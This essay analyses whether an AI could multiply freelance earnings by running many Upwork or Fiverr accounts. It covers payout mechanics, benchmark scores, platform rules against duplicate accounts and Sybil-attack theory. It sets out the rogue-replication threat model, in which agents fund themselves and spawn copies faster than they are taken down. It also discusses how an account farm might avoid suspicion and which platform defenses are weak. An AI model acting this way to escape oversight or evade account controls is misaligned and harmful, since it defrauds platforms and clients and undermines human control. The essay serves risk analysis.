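# Could an AI multiply its freelance income by running thousands of seller accounts?

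## The argument that many copies earn many incomes

Freelance platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr are websites where clients hire people for work that can be delivered over the internet, including logos, translations, bookkeeping and computer code. The client and the worker usually never meet, so the client has to judge the worker by a profile, past reviews and the files that arrive. Much of this work is open to AI systems, which can write code, browse the web and answer messages. An AI model is software, so whoever holds it can run many instances at once. The argument is that if one AI can earn an income as a freelancer, a thousand copies with a thousand accounts can earn a thousand incomes.

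Whether the argument holds matters to people who hope to make money from AI workers and to the platforms that would have to deal with those workers. It also matters to AI safety researchers, who ask whether an AI system outside human control could pay for its own computers. The answer depends a good deal on how a platform turns work into money.

### How one job becomes a payout

On Upwork, a client posts a job and freelancers send proposals. Sending a proposal takes a number of virtual tokens called "Connects", which *About Connects* on Upwork's site prices at $0.15 each. The number depends on factors such as the project's size and the demand for it, and a freelancer can bid extra tokens for a more prominent position. Paying does not guarantee that the client will open the proposal. When Upwork began to charge for bids, the business magazine Entrepreneur reported that many projects drew between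 50 and 100 proposals, and that many clients sorted them in favor of freelancers with experience on the platform.

Upwork's *How payments for milestones and fixed-price contracts work* describes how a freelancer gets paid after agreeing on a fixed price with a client. Before work starts, the client deposits the money for the project, or for its first milestone, in escrow, which Upwork now calls "project funds". Once the freelancer submits the work, the client has 14 days to approve it, request changes or ask for a refund. If the client does nothing, Upwork releases the money. A five-day hold then guards against fraud and chargebacks (card payments that a bank reverses) before the freelancer can withdraw. The wait after submission can therefore reach 19 days, or longer if the client wants revisions.

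Upwork charges the freelancer a fee of between 0% and 15%, fixed for each contract, and says it charges clients on the free plan up to 7.99% on top. At the highest rates, a $100 job costs the client $107.99 and earns the freelancer $85. When the contract ends, the two sides review each other. Upwork's *Leave Feedback on a Contract* describes a double-blind system in which neither side sees the other's review until both have written one or 14 days have passed.

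On Fiverr, by contrast, the freelancer publishes a listing, called a Gig, and waits for a client to order or send a message. Fiverr says freelancers cannot contact new clients first, though they can respond to briefs that clients post. After delivery, the client has three days to accept the work or request revisions, and silence counts as acceptance. The earnings become available 14 days after acceptance, or seven days for some higher-standing sellers. Payouts go through PayPal or Payoneer, a payments company, and each payout method can serve only one account, according to Fiverr's *Withdrawing your earnings & managing payout methods*.

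### Copies, accounts, identities, devices and operators

"A thousand AI freelancers" is ambiguous because it combines several things that can be counted separately. A *copy* is one running instance of an AI model, which can work at the same time as other instances. A *seller account* is a registered profile through which someone offers work and receives payment. The *legal identity* behind it is the person or company that can show documents and hold a bank account. A *device* is the computer or phone that connects to the platform. The *operator* is whoever controls one or more accounts, whether a person, a group or an AI acting on its own.

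The numbers of workers, accounts and payees can differ even without AI, and AI can make the differences much larger. On Upwork, one person may own both a freelancer account and an agency account. An agency's clients pay the agency, which then pays its members, so many workers can share one payee. Fiverr lets 13- to 17-year-olds work through an account owned by a parent or guardian, so the worker and the account holder are different people.

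| Arrangement | Copies | Seller accounts | Legal identities | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A designer with one AI assistant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One account with a large AI workforce behind it | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One copy that tends ten accounts in turn | 1 | 10 | 1 to 10 | 1 |
| A thousand freelancers who each use the same AI model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| An account farm | Any number | 1,000 | Varies | 1 |

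The number of devices is also a separate matter, since a copy can run in a data center and control a browser on another machine, and a human seller may log in from both a phone and a laptop.

An *account farm* is a group of accounts that one operator runs and presents as unrelated people. To a client, it may look just like a thousand freelancers who happen to use the same AI model. But those freelancers would each keep their own earnings, so nobody's income would multiply. The argument about copies works only if one operator receives all the money.

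### Where the argument comes from

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) contains an early version of this argument. The report, from METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examines how close AI agents (language models with tools that let them act, such as a web browser) were to sustaining themselves without people. It lists four abilities such an agent would need: making money ("for example through freelance work or cybercrime"), spending money on computing power, installing itself on new machines, and changing its approach when a strategy fails. An agent with all four could use its income to run more copies of itself, which could then earn money too. The report raises the prospect of "thousands or millions of copies" that spend money to increase their numbers.

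The experiments tested only parts of the loop. Kinniment and colleagues gave four agents twelve tasks, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet or installing a language model on a rented server, and the agents completed only the easiest. None of the tasks required finding a paying client. The agents also often failed to create accounts with web services such as email providers, and for most tasks the researchers supplied the login details themselves. The result is dated, since the models were from 2023, but it does show that doing a job and getting an account to do it from are different problems.

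METR has since called the scenario *rogue replication*: AI systems acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and evade attempts to shut them down. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged that agents on the current trend were very unlikely to manage this in the following six months. It based this partly on the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of human expert work, that a model completes half the time. METR's aggressive projection was about 13 hours by April 2026, and it considered even 20 hours too short for rogue replication. It also noted that agents do worse in messy settings than on benchmarks, since the same agents that solved hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

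That forecast covered a period that is now over, so it is a poor guide to today's strongest models. METR also reasoned that an agent that has to hide from law enforcement or fraud-prevention teams must be far more reliable than one that works undisturbed. This reasoning has held up better, because agents still have to evade those teams even as they get better at coding.

A later METR assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), examined AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that they could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. METR expected the plausible robustness to increase substantially within months. We can infer little about freelancing from this, because an agent hidden inside an AI company could use the company's computers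 and would not need an income.

The economics are clearest in Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, who use that name for an AI system that pays its own way without continuing human involvement. They reduce the matter to two conditions. The agent must break even:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

On the left is expected revenue over some period. On the right are the costs of running the model, of outside tools, of server rental and storage, of transaction fees, and of failed attempts. The agent's copies must also start faster than anyone can take them down:

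$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

If both conditions hold, the population of copies can persist even though individual copies do not. *The AI Risk Spectrum (2025)*, a survey of AI dangers, adds that when copies can adapt, those that make money more efficiently or better evade detection will tend to replace the rest.

This argument does not carry over entirely to freelance platforms. Qu and colleagues recognize that a self-funding agent still depends on a particular host or on an "identity-gated account", and they propose spreading copies over many machines. This works well against a hosting company that switches off a server, but much less well against a freelance platform that closes an account, because a new server does not come with a new legal identity, a payout method or a history of good reviews. They also picture the agent receiving its income in a cryptocurrency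 wallet, since software has trouble getting a bank account, whereas Fiverr pays through PayPal and Payoneer. To multiply its income on a freelance platform, an agent must open accounts faster than it loses them, and making copies faster does not help it open accounts faster.

### Four premises

Put in full, the argument needs four things to be true:

1. One seller account earns more than it costs to run.
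2. Copies are cheap.
3. One operator can open many accounts and keep them.
4. The incomes of those accounts add up.

An account can lose money if the AI cannot do the work well enough. Qu and colleagues cite a 2.5% success rate for agents on the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects, though that figure predates the current models. An account can also lose money when the AI does the work well, because finding work costs money too. If, for illustration, a proposal costs ten Connects, or $1.50, and every proposal for a job is equally likely to win, then with 50 to 100 proposals per job a freelancer would spend an average of $75 to $150 on bids for each job won. A $100 job with a 10% fee brings in $90, so the result would range from a $15 gain to a $60 loss before computing costs. A seller with strong reviews should do better than this and a newcomer worse.

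Copies do look cheap. Qu and colleagues mention one model, MiniMax M2.5, that reportedly costs about one dollar an hour to run under certain configurations. At that rate, a copy that never stopped would cost about $720 a month, and a thousand of them $720,000. That is little compared with a professional's wage, but it is a lot to spend on an account with no orders, so a sensible operator would start a copy only when there was work for it. Copies would not be cheap if typical jobs needed so many attempts that the computing cost more than the client paid. If they are cheap, rival sellers can run them too, and clients might run a copy themselves and skip the platform. Qu and colleagues expect downward pressure on wages wherever work breaks down into standardized digital tasks. Cheaper copies would therefore make it harder for an account to earn much more than its running costs.

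The premise about opening and keeping accounts would be false if platforms demanded proof of identity that an operator could not supply repeatedly, or if they were good at *linking* accounts (inferring that they have the same operator) and closed them quickly. Upwork lists creating duplicate accounts as misuse that can lead to a block, and Fiverr warns that it may permanently disable accounts that share a payout method. Keeping an account matters as much as opening it, because two or three weeks can pass between delivery and payout. The premise isn't specific to AI, so evidence about how account farms fared before language models existed is relevant too.

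The incomes add up only if the accounts do not compete with each other. If one operator's ten accounts bid for the same job, the operator pays for ten proposals and will usually win at most one contract. The incomes also fail to add up if the closure of one account leads to the closure of the rest.

### Why use more than one account?

A thousand copies can work behind a single seller account. One account can serve many clients at once, and an agency can do so openly, so an operator might seem to have no need for more accounts.

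Limits on bidding give little reason to run many accounts, at least on Upwork. Freelancers there can buy as many Connects, the tokens used for bidding, as they want, and a second account would have to buy its own. Fiverr, however, caps listings. Its *Requirements and guidelines for your Gig* allows four for a new seller, ten at Levels 1 and 2, and 30 for a Top Rated seller. The cap matters because a seller who cannot approach new clients depends heavily on being found. Ten new accounts could have 40 listings between them.

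But spreading orders across accounts to get more listings weakens each account's reputation. Fiverr's *New pathways* lists requirements for each seller level, including five completed orders for Level 1 and 40 for Top Rated, along with minimum earnings and a minimum number of different clients. An operator who completed 40 orders through one account would meet the order requirement for Top Rated, the highest level. If the operator spread those orders evenly over ten accounts, each would have four, one short of Level 1. The operator would then have ten beginner accounts instead of what could have been one established account, and clients on this type of site tend to prefer experienced sellers.

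Avoiding suspicion is a more plausible motive for running many accounts, though this is an inference. No single person writes forty reports overnight or answers messages at every hour for months. A seller who claims to be one person and does these things invites questions from clients and the platform, and spreading the same work over many profiles might avoid them. This motive applies only to an operator with something to conceal, because an agency with a declared staff can easily explain high volume.

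That leaves the risk of losing the account, which could stop all new income in a day for an operator who has only one. If several clients are dissatisfied with a freelancer, Upwork stops that freelancer from sending proposals and taking new contracts, according to Upwork's *How we use client feedback to maintain marketplace quality*. Fiverr makes the owner of a permanently disabled account wait 90 days to withdraw any remaining earnings.

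Suppose each account has a 10% chance of being closed in a given month. An operator with one account then has a 10% chance of losing everything that month. With ten accounts whose closures are independent, the chance of losing all of them in the same month is one in ten billion. The expected loss is a tenth of the accounts either way, so having ten accounts makes the operator's income steadier without increasing it. Even this benefit depends on the closures being independent. A platform that links the ten accounts can close them all on the same day, and the duplication itself gives it grounds to do so that it would not have against an operator with one account.

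## What one account can earn

An operator gains from running many accounts only if a single account makes money. That depends largely on how much freelance work an AI can do well enough for a client to pay for it. Researchers have measured this using real freelance jobs as benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models). The benchmarks are much less useful for judging whether an AI could win the jobs, because the AI doesn't have to compete for the work in these tests.

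### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models, created the Remote Labor Index. Most of its 240 projects come from Upwork. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report recruiting 358 freelancers there and paying them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. Each project includes a written brief, the files needed for the job, and a professional's finished work, along with the time and price the professional reported. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects, some above $10,000, raise the average price to about three times the median. The whole set is worth $143,991.

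The jobs vary a lot. One is to make a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another is to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voice-over. In an architecture project, the client supplies a scanned plan, site photos and measurements, and wants a clean floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom.

An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The work passes if a majority judge that it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, reports 94.4% agreement between the evaluators. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a checklist for each project, but found that work could satisfy the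 checklist and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

Scores have risen quickly. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out in October 2025. Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) lists that score alongside results for two other recent models.

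| Model | Scores published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch) | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Mid-2026 | 6.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | about 21.3% |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The best model on this list now completes about two in five projects to a professional standard. The choice of model matters a great deal, since Fable 5.2 completes twice as many projects as Opus 5.5. Part of the improvement since 2025 may come from a better test setup. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. A serious operator could do the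 same, so results from the stronger setup are probably the fairer guide to what an account could deliver.

A seller can't reliably avoid failures by accepting only short jobs, because the time a job takes a person is a poor guide to whether the AI will get it right. METR's time horizon is based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, but the Center for AI Safety found that this assumption fails on the Remote Labor Index, where success rates stayed flat or even rose slightly as human completion time increased. The models still couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they could finish in minutes some digital art or coding that takes a person hours.

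The early successes were mostly in audio editing, logos and advertising images, report writing and data retrieval, according to Scale Labs. Among the early failures, 45.6% involved poor-quality work, which often looked like a child's or an amateur's, and 35.7% involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped too soon. A project could fail in more than one way. These figures are for agents from 2025 and the mix has probably changed, but a seller who specialized in the AI's strong areas should still do better than the average score.

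### Simple jobs and software jobs

A new account is unlikely to start with architecture. Upwork's benchmark, *UpBench* (2025), is closer to the bottom of the market. It contains 322 real Upwork jobs, chosen to be simple and well defined, in fields such as software, design, writing and analytics. *UpBench* turns each job post into a rubric, a list of criteria that graders can check one by one. Many posts already contain such criteria, for example a file type, a minimum number of entries or valid email addresses.

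A rubric suits a job like collecting 500 valid email addresses in a spreadsheet better than it suits an animated film, because the client will probably pay for any spreadsheet that meets that description. An AI can also check much of this work before delivering it. But jobs like this are also the easiest for clients to give to an AI directly.

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark contains more than 1,400 programming jobs from Upwork that together paid over $1 million, according to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The jobs range from small bug fixes to features worth up to $32,000. Automated tests run the finished software from end to end, whereas most benchmarks of paid work need people to judge the result. Experienced engineers checked the tests three times. In a separate group of tasks, the model acts as a manager and picks the best of several technical proposals,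 and the benchmark compares its choice with the real manager's.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, passed 26.2% of the programming tasks and 44.9% of the management tasks, for notional earnings of $403,000. Today's models are far better programmers, but the $403,000 overstates what a seller account would have earned at the time. It includes money for choosing among proposals, which is normally the client's job on a freelance platform.

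### Work that comes without a complete brief

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, covers the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks. In all three, somebody has written down what the client wants before the AI starts. Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful as scores rise, but they point out that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI could take over an entire digital profession. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out work that requires contact with a client, such as tutoring or customer service, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results.

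Epoch AI then tested AI models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the points on a grading rubric on average. This does not mean that the work on 65% of the tasks was good enough to use. In a later round that included newer models, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

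An employer may well have a higher standard than someone who wants a cheap logo quickly. Even so, work that earns two-thirds of the points can still be unacceptable to a client, and that affects income. On a fixed-price contract, a client who gets a floor plan with one wrong wall has no obvious reason to pay even part of the price.

### From solved jobs to income

The Remote Labor Index's "dollars earned" measure adds up the prices of all the projects an AI completes successfully. If Fable 5.2's 41.3% success rate held equally for cheap and expensive projects, it would have "earned" about $59,000 of the $143,991. No seller account could expect to receive that sum.

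The first obstacle is winning the contracts. If each proposal has a one in 50 chance, an account needs 12,000 proposals to win 240 contracts. At the earlier figure of $1.50 per proposal, bidding alone would cost $18,000. The seller would have to win the expensive projects as well as the cheap ones, and clients with a lot of money at stake have more reason to insist on an established freelancer.

After that, the AI has to judge whether its work is good enough to send, and AI models have been bad at this. The Center for AI Safety built an AI agent that opened the files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the work. Its designers adjusted it until it passed about 3% of older models' projects, matching the rate for human reviewers. On newer models it was much too lenient, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects where people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's where people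 passed 8.33%.

Based on these numbers, even if the judge recognized every good piece of work, at most 35% of the GPT-5.5 projects it approved, and 44% of the Opus 4.8 ones, were acceptable. An unattended account that delivered whatever this judge approved would send out more bad work than good. Newer models may be better judges, but the weakness could persist. According to the Center for AI Safety, checking a 3D model properly takes the same skill with professional software as making one, so an AI judge tends to share the AI worker's blind spots.

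Real clients could be more lenient than the benchmark's evaluators because they may check the work less carefully. On the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. The evaluators caught this because they opened the model. A busy client might look only at the picture and approve it, or let the review period run out. But a client who later hands the file to a builder will find the problem, and the seller may then face a bad review or a dispute.

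Revisions can also help or hurt earnings. The benchmark scores a finished delivery, whereas a client can say what is wrong and let the seller try again, which should rescue some failed jobs. But each round takes more computing, delays the payout, and requires the AI to understand complaints that may be vague or contradictory.

### What the computing costs

The cost of the AI itself is hard to pin down, because the models with the best scores cost much more than the dollar an hour reported for MiniMax M2.5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $40 per million tokens of output. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on a set of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis. That is about $35 an hour, which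 is still less than many professionals charge.

Those tests were not freelance jobs. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50 of computing per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. It intended most projects to finish before reaching these limits, so the typical cost must have been lower. But the limits are still large compared with the median project price of $200.

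An account's income also has to cover the computing cost of failed projects. If a model spends $c$ dollars on each project and a fraction $s$ of them succeed, the computing cost per accepted project is $c/s$. For Fable 5, spending its full $150 and succeeding 15.8% of the time, this is $949. For Opus 4.8, with its $50 limit and 8.3% success rate, it is about $600. Fable 5.2 has a higher success rate, so its cost would be $363 if it also needed $150 per project, and $121 if it needed $50. These are upper limits, but they show why a model that costs less per project can cost more per accepted project, and why a better model can make a losing business profitable even if clients pay the same.

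An operator could save money by using cheaper, faster models for routine steps and an expensive one only when they get stuck, as O'Shei recommends for AI agents in general. Messages to clients are an obvious candidate for the cheaper, faster models, because Fable 5.2 took more than four minutes to begin its answers in the tests.

### A month's income

The pieces fit into one formula. An account's net monthly income is

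$$I = n\,w\,\bigl[\,s\,p\,(1-f) - c\,\bigr] - n\,b - k$$

where

- $n$ is the number of proposals it sends in a month, and $b$ the cost of each one
- $w$ is the chance that a proposal wins a contract
- $p$ is the price of a contract, and $f$ the share that the platform keeps
- $s$ is the chance that the client ends up accepting and paying for the work
- $c$ is the computing cost of a contract, including retries and revisions
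- $k$ covers fixed monthly costs, such as a rented server.

The bracket is the average profit per contract won. The account earns that profit on only $nw$ contracts but pays for all $n$ proposals. For simplicity, the formula assumes that a client who rejects the work gets all the money back.

This example assumes an account that sends 200 proposals a month at $1.50 each. It charges $200 per contract, the median price in the Remote Labor Index, and Upwork keeps 10%. Computing costs $50 per contract and fixed costs are $20. The price looks realistic for an ordinary freelancer, since the freelancers Mazeika and colleagues recruited had earned an average of $23,364 on Upwork over an average of 89 jobs, or about $260 a job. The chances of winning a contract and of satisfying the client are harder to guess, so the table shows results for two values of each.

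| | Client accepts 41% of the work | Client accepts 80% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, wins 1 bid in 50 | –$225 | $56 |
| Established seller, wins 1 bid in 20 | –$82 | $620 |

The 41% is Fable 5.2's benchmark score. The 80% is an assumed figure for an account that picks its jobs well and makes good use of revisions. Both winning chances are also assumptions. To break even, the newcomer would need to satisfy 72% of its clients and the established seller 46%.

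The least believable entry in the table is the established seller with a 41% acceptance rate. An account that disappoints three clients in five would soon lose the reviews that let it win one bid in 20, and Upwork might stop it from bidding. In practice $w$ depends on $s$, so the quality of the work affects both the payment for the current job and the chance of getting the next one.

The result also depends heavily on price and computing cost. If contracts paid $600 and nothing else changed, even the newcomer with a 41% acceptance rate would make $366 a month. This is optimistic, because larger jobs tend to need more Connects and more computing. Still, the finding that longer projects are no harder for AI suggests that an account should aim for them if it can win them. If computing cost $150 per contract, a $200 job would lose money even with 80% acceptance, because the average payment would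 be $144, and winning more jobs would increase the loss.

Prices may also change as clients adopt AI themselves. *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's joint study with Upwork published in November 2026, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. Clients are asking for AI in more kinds of projects. This outlook is better for sellers than a collapse in prices, though the larger budgets may go to people who can combine AI with other skills rather than to an AI working alone.

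One copy of the AI could do all the work the account gets in each of these cases. At the benchmark's limit of 24 hours per contract, ten contracts a month would keep it busy for ten days, and the newcomer's four would take four days at most. A second copy behind the same account would add nothing to its income, because the account has too few clients.

### The newcomer's problem

When clients are satisfied, the established seller in the example makes $620 a month and the newcomer makes $56, although the same AI does the same work for both. The difference is the value of a reputation, which a new account lacks even if it uses a good model. Clients can't tell from a profile without reviews whether the seller is skilled.

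The economist Amanda Pallais studied this problem in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014), an experiment on oDesk, one of the two platforms that became Upwork. Pallais hired a random selection of applicants and then left public reviews, some brief and some detailed. Because she chose at random, differences in ability could not explain any later difference between the workers she hired and those she didn't. The workers she hired did better on the platform afterward, and a more detailed review helped too. A first job therefore gives a worker both money and evidence that other clients can see.

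The experiment also explains why clients are slow to hire newcomers. A client who hires an unknown worker bears the risk of bad work, while the worker and later clients get most of the benefit of finding out that the worker is good. Pallais hired people, but the same reasoning applies to an AI seller. If anything, clients would be more cautious if they suspected that an unreviewed profile belonged to an unattended AI.

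Freelancers without reviews used to be able to stand out by writing a careful proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert used data from Freelancer.com to study how language models changed this. Before the models became available, employers were willing to pay more for workers whose cover letters were tailored to the job, but afterward they were not. Tailored letters had been informative because they took effort, and workers who were serious about the job and able to do it had more reason to make that effort. Employers could learn very little from a tailored letter once anybody could produce one in seconds.

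Galdin and Silbert also modeled a market in which letters carry no information. In their simulation, employers hire the ablest workers less often and the least able more often. An AI seller can write 200 tailored proposals a month at almost no cost, but so can its rivals, and the proposals no longer persuade employers. A mediocre AI might gain a little from this, while an excellent one would find it harder to show its ability until it had reviews.

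The newcomer could build a reputation by charging less. Suppose it has to charge $100 instead of $200 to win its four contracts a month, and satisfies 80% of its clients. It would then lose $232 a month, or $696 over three months, which is a little more than the established seller makes in one month. That is a good investment for a freelancer who expects to keep the account for years, but not for an operator whose account may not last until the fifth month.

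## What platforms forbid, and what counts as a duplicate

A platform may close an account before the fifth month for breaking the rules, and an operator with a thousand accounts breaks several rules from the start. The platforms whose terms matter here include Upwork, Fiverr, Freelancer.com (a marketplace where freelancers bid for projects) and Prolific, which pays people to take part in research studies.

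### One person, one account

Upwork allows one account per person and describes it as an account for life. Someone who closed an account years ago or forgot the password has to reopen or recover it rather than open a new one. The account includes any freelancer, agency and client profiles the person has. Upwork makes exceptions, for example for people who pay taxes in more than one country, but they have to contact the company and send documents.

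Fiverr's *Community Standards* also set a limit of one account for both buying and selling. The only exception is that a seller can also have a "seat" in a Team Account. Freelancer.com's *User Agreement* (2025) ties each free account to an individual, even if that person adds a company name. A company can become a user itself by paying for a corporate account. Prolific bans duplicate accounts, and people whose accounts it has closed can't open new ones.

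If people could transfer their accounts, an operator could get around a one-account limit by buying a thousand of them. Upwork's *Represent yourself authentically* therefore prohibits sharing, selling or transferring an account, and even letting someone else log in to work or send messages. Fiverr forbids people to use their own details to create a profile for someone else. Freelancer.com forbids users to share their login details, and its undated page *Violations that lead to account closure* includes buying and selling accounts among the offenses for which closure is final. Prolific warns that renting or lending an account could be a crime.

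An agency is the legitimate way to sell many people's work under one name. Upwork's *Join an agency* describes it as a team of freelancers who work together under one profile. Members join by invitation, and each still needs an account. According to an older Upwork summary of the rules, freelancers can also subcontract fixed-price work, but they can subcontract hourly work only through an agency.

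### Accounts run by AI

Upwork's *Use bots and other automation properly* bans scripts, browser extensions and outside services that send requests automatically or act faster than a human could, unless Upwork has approved them. Even an approved tool may not spam clients with proposals.

In August 2026, Upwork launched an official server that connects AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT to a user's account (Upwork, 2026). It uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI tools to outside services. A freelancer's agent can look for suitable jobs, draft proposals, retrieve client messages and submit finished work. Every connection goes through an authenticated Upwork account, so the AI acts for the account holder and doesn't have an account of its own.

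Upwork had tested the feature earlier in the summer. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, summarizes the rules for that trial in its *Change record* (2026). An agent could search jobs and view profiles freely, but the user had to confirm each proposal or message before it went out. The user also had to log in to Upwork personally to sign a contract or move money. Proposals and messages written by the agent were labeled as such, and the user was responsible for everything the agent did. The terms may have changed since, although a client Upwork quoted at the launch still described confirming every change.

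Having to confirm each proposal becomes a large burden when an operator runs many accounts. If checking a proposal takes 30 seconds, the 200 proposals a month in the earlier example take an hour and 40 minutes. For a thousand accounts, checking takes almost 1,700 hours a month, which is full-time work for about ten people. An operator could have software confirm the proposals, but that would defeat the purpose of the rule and give Upwork another reason to close the accounts.

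The other marketplaces also restrict automation. Fiverr bans automated mass messages. It also bans using AI-generated pictures or videos to impersonate someone when creating or verifying an account. Freelancer.com bans all automated access without written permission. These rules limit how software uses the site, not whether a seller may use AI to make a logo.

Prolific is stricter about the work itself. Its help page *Why is my participant account on hold?* lists completing a study with a language model as a reason for a hold, unless the study explicitly permits it. Researchers there pay for a person's answers, so an AI's answer is worthless to them however good it is. The *Acceptable Use Policy* of Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, gives a similar reason, describing the work as an exercise of human judgment. By contrast, most clients on Upwork are paying for a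 file, and some won't care who or what made it.

### What a breach costs

Fiverr warns of permanent suspension for duplicate accounts, but its *How we enforce policies* also lists multiple accounts as a reason for losing only the right to sell. A seller who loses that right can finish current orders and, according to Fiverr's *Policy Violations Explained*, withdraw cleared earnings. A suspended seller faces the 90-day wait described earlier. Users have six months to appeal, though some of Fiverr's notices call the decision irreversible.

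On Upwork, penalties range from warnings to permanent blocks, and even a temporary restriction can stop a freelancer from sending proposals and receiving payment. Upwork (2026) reports that users appealed 110,487 content-moderation suspensions in 2025 and that 32,980 of the appeals, about 30%, succeeded. Staff review every appeal, and the median review takes eight hours. The 30% isn't an error rate for duplicate accounts, because it covers many kinds of violation and some appeals succeed only after the user supplies new details. Still, it suggests an honest seller has a fair chance of getting an account back.

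Freelancer.com gives itself the broadest powers over a seller's money. Its *User Agreement* lets it freeze funds if it believes that the beneficiary of a payment is someone other than the account holder. It can also fine a user up to $3,000 for each breach and take the fine from the account. The maximum fine would equal almost five months of profit for the established seller in the earlier example. The operator could limit its losses by withdrawing money often, but the company may delay withdrawals by up to 15 days.

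Prolific lets people whose accounts are on hold withdraw what they have already earned. An appeal can take four weeks or longer, and Prolific doesn't disclose the exact reason for a hold because doing so could help people get around its checks. But if Toloka, a data-labeling platform, catches someone with several accounts, that person loses the earnings in all of them. When a platform closes an account, the operator can therefore lose the account's reputation and also face anything from a delay to the loss of the entire balance.

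### How one party can pose as many

Platforms count people because almost everything else about a seller is easy to multiply. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) explained this problem in computer networks that anyone can join. As a safeguard, such networks often store a file on several computers or ask several for the same answer. This doesn't work if the computers all belong to one attacker.

Douceur assumes that participants know each other only through messages, that no central authority vouches for anyone, and that cryptography prevents participants from forging each other's signatures. Signatures can then show that two messages come from the same source, but not that they come from different sources, because one participant can create as many signing keys as it likes.

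A participant could try to tell real newcomers from fake ones by giving each a test that uses up some resource, such as a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer to pass. If an attacker has $\rho$ times that computer's resources, it can pass as at least

$$g = \lfloor \rho \rfloor$$

separate participants, where the brackets mean rounding down. That is the best case, in which everyone takes the test at once. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer for each one and create an unlimited number of identities.

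Recommendations don't solve the problem either. If a network accepts any newcomer whom $q$ existing members vouch for, attackers who control $q$ accepted identities can add as many new ones as they want. If honest members don't coordinate their tests of newcomers, even an attacker with a single weak computer can create multiple identities by satisfying a different group of $q$ members each time. With 1,000 honest members and five recommendations per newcomer, that attacker could create 200 identities. Douceur concludes that a network without a central authority can prevent the attack only under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination.

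The company that runs a freelance platform is a central authority, so the argument doesn't prove that duplicates are unstoppable there, but it does show which defenses are weak. A skills test resembles Douceur's puzzle, and an operator with enough computing power could have a thousand copies of an AI pass it. Reviews resemble recommendations, and an operator that also controls client accounts could use them to praise its sellers. Fiverr bans using purchases from multiple accounts to inflate a seller's rating. To enforce a limit of one account per person, the company needs evidence from outside the platform, such as an identity document, that an operator can't produce by running more software.

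### Why newcomers pay for cheap identities

New identities cause trouble even when people use them one at a time. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick (2001), models this as a game with many players. In each round, players pair off at random and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Everyone can see how a player has behaved under the current name, but players can switch to a new name for free. Some players leave after every round and newcomers replace them, so nobody can tell a newcomer from a cheat with a new name. Players also sometimes cheat by mistake.

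Suppose the payoffs to a player in each round are as follows.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | –1 |
| Player cheats | 2 | 0 |

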